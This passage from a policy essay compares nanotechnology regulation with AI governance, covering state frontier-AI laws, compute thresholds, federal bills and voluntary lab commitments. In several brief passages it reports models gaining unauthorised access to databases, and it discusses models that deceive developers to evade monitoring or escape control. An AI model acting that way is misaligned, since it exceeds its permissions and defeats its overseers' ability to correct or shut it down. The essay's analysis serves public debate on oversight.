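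They also described a form of self-regulation that companies adopt only under threat of legislation. This suggests that the parts of Lin's plan could have supported one another, since the draft rules would have given companies a reason to test. But a general rule would apply even to companies that had volunteered, so a company could stay silent and hope that others would do enough to prevent the rule. The threat would work better if companies that had already supplied good data were exempt or faced lighter duties.

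EPA's interim report raised the possibility of compulsory reporting and testing. It came out in January 2009, nearly six months after the deadline for voluntary reports.

### American law after 2007

EPA could already regulate some nanomaterials under existing law. In October 2008 it announced that carbon nanotubes are chemically distinct from graphite and other forms of carbon on the TSCA Inventory, so a company had to notify it before making an unlisted nanotube. EPA had received more than 50 new-chemical notices for nanomaterials since January 2005. Where necessary, it required gloves and respirators, limited releases into the environment or ordered tests. The existing law therefore worked better for nanotubes than the gap analyses might suggest, although nanoscale titanium dioxide still counted as an existing chemical.

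EPA proposed a reporting rule for such materials in April 2015 and published the final version on 12 January 2017, and the rule took effect that August. It was the first federal environmental regulation with reporting requirements specifically for nanoscale materials, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *EPA Issues Final Rule Requiring Reporting on Nanoscale Substances* (2017). Companies had to report once on each nanoscale form they already made or processed, and must report any new form before they start making or processing it (Federal Register, 2017). Reports must give the chemical identity, production volume, methods of manufacture, likely exposure and any existing health and environmental data.

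The rule does not require new tests. Nanowerk (2017) reported that EPA would use the information to decide whether further action was necessary, and that collecting it did not mean the agency had concluded that nanomaterials are harmful. Small manufacturers are exempt, which matters because the industry has many start-ups.

EPA issued the rule under section 8(a) of TSCA, a power it had held since 1976, so it could have required these reports when Lin was writing. Kuzma had said that the government lacked the will to use its existing powers, and the ten-year delay supports her claim.

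Congress, meanwhile, had amended TSCA through the Lautenberg Chemical Safety Act of 2016, which requires EPA to reach a decision about the risk of each new chemical before manufacture begins. It lets EPA order tests without first showing that a chemical may be dangerous, and it removed the "least burdensome" requirement. These changes fixed some of the worst defects Davies had found. The act also required EPA to plan for alternatives to animal testing, and *U.S. Federal Agency Interests and Key Considerations for New Approach Methodologies* describes the strategy EPA published in 2018. Faster alternatives would help with the testing part of Lin's plan. But Congress left the definition of a chemical unchanged, so a smaller particle of a listed chemical still does not count as a new chemical.

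The Modernization of Cosmetics Regulation Act of 2022 later made cosmetics companies register their factories, list their products and ingredients, and report serious injuries. It also allowed the FDA to order recalls. The act applies to all cosmetics and has no special rules for nanomaterials.

Congress has not passed a nanotechnology statute like the ones Davies and Albert C. Lin proposed. EPA's *Control of Nanoscale Materials under the Toxic Substances Control Act* presents the 2017 reporting rule and the notices for new chemicals as the main parts of the agency's approach.

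### European law after 2007

The European Union included rules on nanomaterials in its general laws on cosmetics, food and chemicals. Its Cosmetics Regulation of 2009 required companies to label nanoscale ingredients with the word "nano" and, in most cases, to notify the European Commission six months before selling a product that contained them. The Commission later banned several nanomaterials in cosmetics under the regulation, including colloidal silver, gold and platinum. The ban applied to new products from February 2025 and to all products on sale from November 2025.

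The EU's Novel Food Regulation of 2015 requires food made of engineered nanomaterials to be authorised before sale. REACH, the EU's chemicals law, had covered nanomaterials only in general terms. In 2018 the Commission changed the law's annexes so that from January 2020 companies registering a chemical had to describe its nanoscale forms and supply safety information about them.

REACH registration still depends on weight and starts at one tonne a year. In 2012, France set a threshold one ten-thousandth of that for its own compulsory reporting scheme. The scheme applied to anyone who produced, distributed or imported more than 100 grams of nanomaterials a year, according to *National Survey of Workplaces Handling and Manufacturing Nanomaterials*.

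The main legal steps fit the five possible responses as follows:

| Year | Step | Response | Specific to nanomaterials? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | EPA announces that carbon nanotubes are distinct from listed forms of carbon | Enforce existing law | Yes |
| 2009 | EU Cosmetics Regulation | Amend general law | In part |
| 2012 | French reporting scheme | Amend general law | Yes |
| 2015 | EU Novel Food Regulation | Amend general law | In part |
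| 2016 | Reform of TSCA | Amend general law | No |
| 2017 | EPA reporting rule | New rule under existing law | Yes |
| 2018 | Changes to the REACH annexes | New rule under existing law | Yes |
| 2022 | US cosmetics reform | Amend general law | No |

The two EU regulations formally replaced older ones, but they revised general law rather than creating statutes about nanotechnology. None of these governments created a nanotechnology agency. The Europeans got many of the special provisions that American reformers wanted by adding them to laws they were already revising, an opportunity Congress also had in 2016 but did not use.

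### How the plan fared

Nobody carried out Lin's plan as he described it. EPA had no contingency rule ready in 2009, when its own report showed how little information companies were volunteering, and it took another eight years to finish a rule that requires only existing information. In 2024, *Carbon Nanodot–Microbe–Plant Nexus in Agroecosystem and Antimicrobial Applications* still named the lack of exposure and hazard data as an obstacle to strict regulation, although some of the policy it describes dates from about 2010. A well-funded version of Lin's plan, with rules drafted in advance, might have worked better.

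But Lin recommended the plan because it seemed more practical than stricter law, and later events count against that reason. Draft rules met resistance too. According to Denison, some companies opposed even having to tell EPA that they would make a nanotube differently from the way it had approved. Legislation was also quicker. Congress passed its general reform of TSCA seven months before EPA published the nanotechnology rule, though the reform did less for nanomaterials in particular.

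The evidence against plan B's reliance on voluntary action is stronger, because both the American and British governments tried it and got few replies. That doesn't show that people would have been better protected if Congress had passed a statute in 2007. EPA might have used the law to find a dangerous product early, or it might have built up a long queue of applications, since Davies's scheme would have depended on the same slow tests. Europe is an imperfect comparison, because its general chemicals law was already stricter and its special provisions arrived gradually over more than a decade.

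The absence of a known epidemic does not settle the matter either. One would expect to see none by 2026 if most nanomaterials on sale are safe, but also if some of them cause a disease that takes 30 years to appear. People first exposed in 2007 would not fall ill from such a disease until about 2037.

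## Applying the same test to AI: existing law, new statutes or a new agency

Legislators deciding whether existing law can deal with AI face the same question Lin raised about nanotechnology, though nothing suggests that his paper influenced AI policy.

Comparing the two technologies directly in 2023, Andrew Maynard, formerly chief science adviser to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, argued that nanotechnology had avoided setbacks because a wide range of people helped to guide its development, and that time was running out to do the same for AI. Consulting widely is good advice, but it has limits. EPA promoted its voluntary programme widely, and few companies joined.

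### What existing law covers

Existing law already applies to many harms from AI. In 2023 four federal agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission, said jointly that their powers cover automated systems just as they cover other practices. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In a case against Workday, whose software screens job applications, a federal judge in California ruled the same month that an applicant could sue for age discrimination on behalf of other applicants too.

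The government also seems to have some control over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. One bill now before Congress would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Kuzma's point about EPA, that the government had enough power if it chose to use it, may therefore hold for AI too. But an approval practice that no statute requires can end whenever an administration loses interest.

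The case that existing law falls short is strongest for harms that occur before a product is sold. A developer can run a powerful model internally for months, and no general federal statute requires it to test the model first or disclose the results. Product liability helps only after someone is hurt and can show what caused the injury. Criminal law mostly depends on intent, so if an AI agent breaks into a database that nobody told it to attack, prosecutors may have no one to charge. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that models have already exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to external databases.

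A court can also award more than a company can pay. Albert C. Lin's proposed bond for nanomaterials would have dealt with that problem, and the same kind of bond would suit an AI developer that could cause more damage than its assets would cover.

Existing law works unevenly for AI, as it did for nanotechnology, where it was adequate for drugs but poor for cosmetics. It is a reasonable answer to a biased hiring tool, but it gives officials little warning of what a frontier model can do.

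### Lin's objections in the AI debate

That division also settles most of the Status Quo objection. The Trump administration has been the most powerful advocate of Other Harms, the claim that new rules would do more damage than they prevent. It opposed state AI laws because it feared overregulation would discourage development, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. In November 2026 President Trump still opposed strong regulation of any kind.

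David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the administration, had a narrower complaint. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he warned that a proposed safety rule for models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations would burden smaller developers and give better-funded laboratories an edge. This is a good argument against a rule that ignores company size. But Anthropic, the AI company that proposed this threshold, wants it to apply to large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

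Some people inside AI companies support self-regulation. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits on how capable their models become. Each laboratory would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures.

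The usual reply is that companies will regulate themselves only as far as their interests allow. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Consumer Reports and other groups told the Senate that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The following month *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than a rival bill in Congress and arguably a step back from present law. That is one journalist's opinion, but it points to companies' ability to help write the law that replaces self-regulation, a problem Lin's version of the objection did not include.

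The objection from the precautionary principle is that lawmakers are acting on unconfirmed fears. Singer and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", because early rules may entrench bad policy and late ones may leave people exposed. As with nanomaterials, the severity of the rule matters. Illinois's new law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. If yearly audits cost $10 million, they would pay for themselves by lowering the annual chance of a $1 billion loss by one percentage point. Nobody can measure that probability well, so this calculation doesn't prove that audits are worthwhile, but arguing for audits requires a much weaker premise than arguing for a ban.

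In 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made an argument about AI that parallels Ordinary Materials. They argued that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity and the internet, and that its effects will take decades to spread through society. If they are right, a government could mostly regulate what people do with AI and leave the models alone. Marchant and colleagues' principle is the right test here, since it permits special rules only where there is evidence of special risk. A model that can find unknown software flaws and break into other people's systems by itself poses a risk that a spreadsheet does not. This justifies special rules for models with such abilities, but not for everything sold as AI.

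### New statutes and proposed agencies

American states have mostly responded to AI with new statutes, the fourth of the five responses. For nanotechnology, governments usually amended general laws. California had no equivalent of TSCA for software, so it had less to amend.

| Measure | Response | Position in December 2026 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | New statute | In force | Published safety frameworks, incident reports |
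| New York's RAISE Act | New statute | Takes effect January 2027 | Published safety protocols, incident reports |
| Illinois's SB 315 | New statute | Takes effect January 2027 | Similar duties, with yearly outside audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | New statute | Law since 2024, with duties arriving in stages | Risk assessment for the most capable models |
| FRONTIER Act | New statute and regulator | Bill | Independent evaluation, no binding federal safety standards |
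| MONITOR Act | New statute and regulator | Bill | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | New statute and regulator | Discussion draft | Government standards and testing |

The state laws rely heavily on companies' own plans. Under the Illinois law, a large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that an auditor with no financial interest in the company will check each year whether it complies. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company subject to the audits, with revenue just over $500 million, the maximum first penalty is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue. A company might rationally pay that to avoid delaying an important model, although it would also have to consider its reputation.

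Audits address a criticism of California's law. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the law holds companies to their commitments but includes no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Illinois auditor will verify more, but will mainly check whether the company follows the framework it wrote itself, so a company with undemanding standards could pass.

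Each of the three federal proposals would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ most in who sets and applies the standards. FRONTIER and MONITOR would use independent verification organisations, while the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external use. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, filling the gap left by criminal law. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

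Lin's warning about practical challenges still applies in Congress. By mid-September 2026, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. The states moved faster, although New York's RAISE Act still took months to reach its final form. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December and signed an amended version in March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

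A federal statute could also reduce protection by overriding state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called another bill, the Great American AI Act, the best federal safety framework proposed by July 2026, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would displace so many state laws. The stricter-law argument assumes that a new law adds to the old ones, and in a federal system that assumption has to be checked. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

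### Computing power as a regulatory threshold

California, New York and Illinois all use the same regulatory threshold, defining a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Illinois includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, in the count, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by dividing training into stages.

Computing power, like weight in the old chemical rules, is easy to count but does not measure danger directly. Kaplan disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. Sacks had associated leading models with roughly 10²⁷. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum discussion, adds that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, and one participant pointed out that the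 company's largest models may still exceed the threshold.

The mismatch grows as training methods improve. Suppose a dangerous ability takes C operations to produce today, and that number falls by a factor of g each year. It reaches a threshold T after log(C/T) / log(g) years. If C is 3 × 10²⁶ and g is 3, it takes one year to reach the 10²⁶ threshold, after which developers can produce the ability without crossing it. With a threshold of 10²⁵, that takes about 3.1 years. If g were 10, the lower threshold would give regulators only one more year than the higher one. EPA's weight exemption did not become outdated in this way, because a gram of a given powder has the same surface area every year.

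The revenue test does not close this gap, because it exempts small companies without adding those that train efficiently enough to stay below the computing threshold. In California and Illinois, a "large frontier developer" must have more than $500 million in annual revenue and must also have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A company with $50 billion in revenue would be outside the definition if all its models were below that threshold. If it had trained one model above the threshold, it would have the duties of a frontier developer, but its models below the threshold still would not count as frontier models.

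New York's original law offered a partial remedy. It also covered models made by knowledge distillation, in which developers use a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The distillation had to cost more than $5 million in computing, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). New York dropped this provision when it amended the law to adopt California's definition, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Uniform definitions make compliance easier, but this change removed the provision best suited to small, capable models.

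Officials can at least revise a threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), although the legislature still has to adopt them. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, but it also lets the European Commission designate a model below that threshold on other grounds. This power is valuable because it does not depend on guessing the right number in advance.

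Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, argued that regulators should also consider a model's abilities and how much AI is speeding up research. According to IT之家, McCandlish said the 10²⁶ threshold had already excluded an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, from the rules. McCandlish said a lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company thinks it trains more efficiently.

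A model's abilities are harder to measure than the number of operations used to train it. One possible measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. It doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, which can make a model much better at writing code or solving scientific problems. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Nanotechnology regulators had the same trouble finding a measure to replace weight.

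### Voluntary commitments as an interim plan

The closest current match to Lin's interim plan is the White House's agreement with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies made four commitments in September 2026 and agreed dates for them in December. By 31 December, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

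The accord covers more of its industry's leading firms than EPA's programme did, but it has the same weakness as Lin's later plan B. A company can meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, whatever the auditor later finds. The accord also lacks the other half of Lin's 2007 plan, which was to have rules ready if the tests went badly. Any of the three federal proposals could supply those rules if Congress passed it and made it take effect depending on test results, rather than on a date 18 months away.

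Outside testing has begun, along with disputes over what the public may see. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. The company said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. That may be a sound reason, and METR had the right to disclose the redactions, but readers still have to trust the evaluators because they cannot see that evidence themselves.

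Anthropic announced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it also plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams. This would produce better evidence than a form that companies fill in themselves, but it is one company's plan, and competitors are free to do less.

California's law is a compulsory version of the same idea. Singer and colleagues describe it as a way to generate evidence for later policy, in which companies design and disclose their safety practices and public bodies check the claims. They do not want it to be the final form of regulation. Compulsory disclosure avoids the main failure of EPA's programme, because companies cannot decline to take part.

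It is again difficult to say what ends the interim. According to Bullock, White House attitudes changed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, in April 2026. Politicians therefore responded to evidence of a capability before there were many victims, which one would not have expected from Lin's 2006 forecast.

Parts of the new laws still apply only after someone has been harmed, however. Illinois requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve actual harm, such as death or injury caused by losing control of a model. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. A model that escaped control without hurting or deceiving anyone might not count as an incident. Officials could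 still learn of such a case from the summaries that large developers must send the state, usually every three months, on the risks of using models internally.

### Limits of the parallel

Frontier AI has far fewer developers than nanotechnology had. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the original FRONTIER Act, said it focused on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A regulator can put evaluators inside six companies but not inside 1,000. Davies's kind of approval scheme is therefore more practical for frontier AI than it was for nanotechnology, at least until cheaper training lets many more developers build dangerous models.

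AI also changes faster. A toxicity test on a nanotube remains useful for as long as factories make that nanotube, but a safety test on an AI model is much less informative about the model's successor. Lin's plan depended on testing being able to catch up if governments paid for enough of it. With AI, regulators may have to slow development for testing to catch up. The SAFE AI Act would let the government do this by limiting how quickly companies increase their models' capabilities.

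Most nanomaterials have a few known uses, and Davies could exempt whole categories of products. A general-purpose AI model can both draft letters and look for security flaws. Laws organised by use will miss some of its risks, but a rule for the model itself also affects every harmless use.

The timing of the possible harms also differs. Nanomaterials might cause a disease that takes decades to appear, but the first serious AI accident could be catastrophic. Nobody can switch off particles in a river or a lung, whereas a company can switch off an AI model that runs only on its own computers. But the company cannot recall a model that others have copied, and it might be impossible to switch off a model that had escaped its developer's control.
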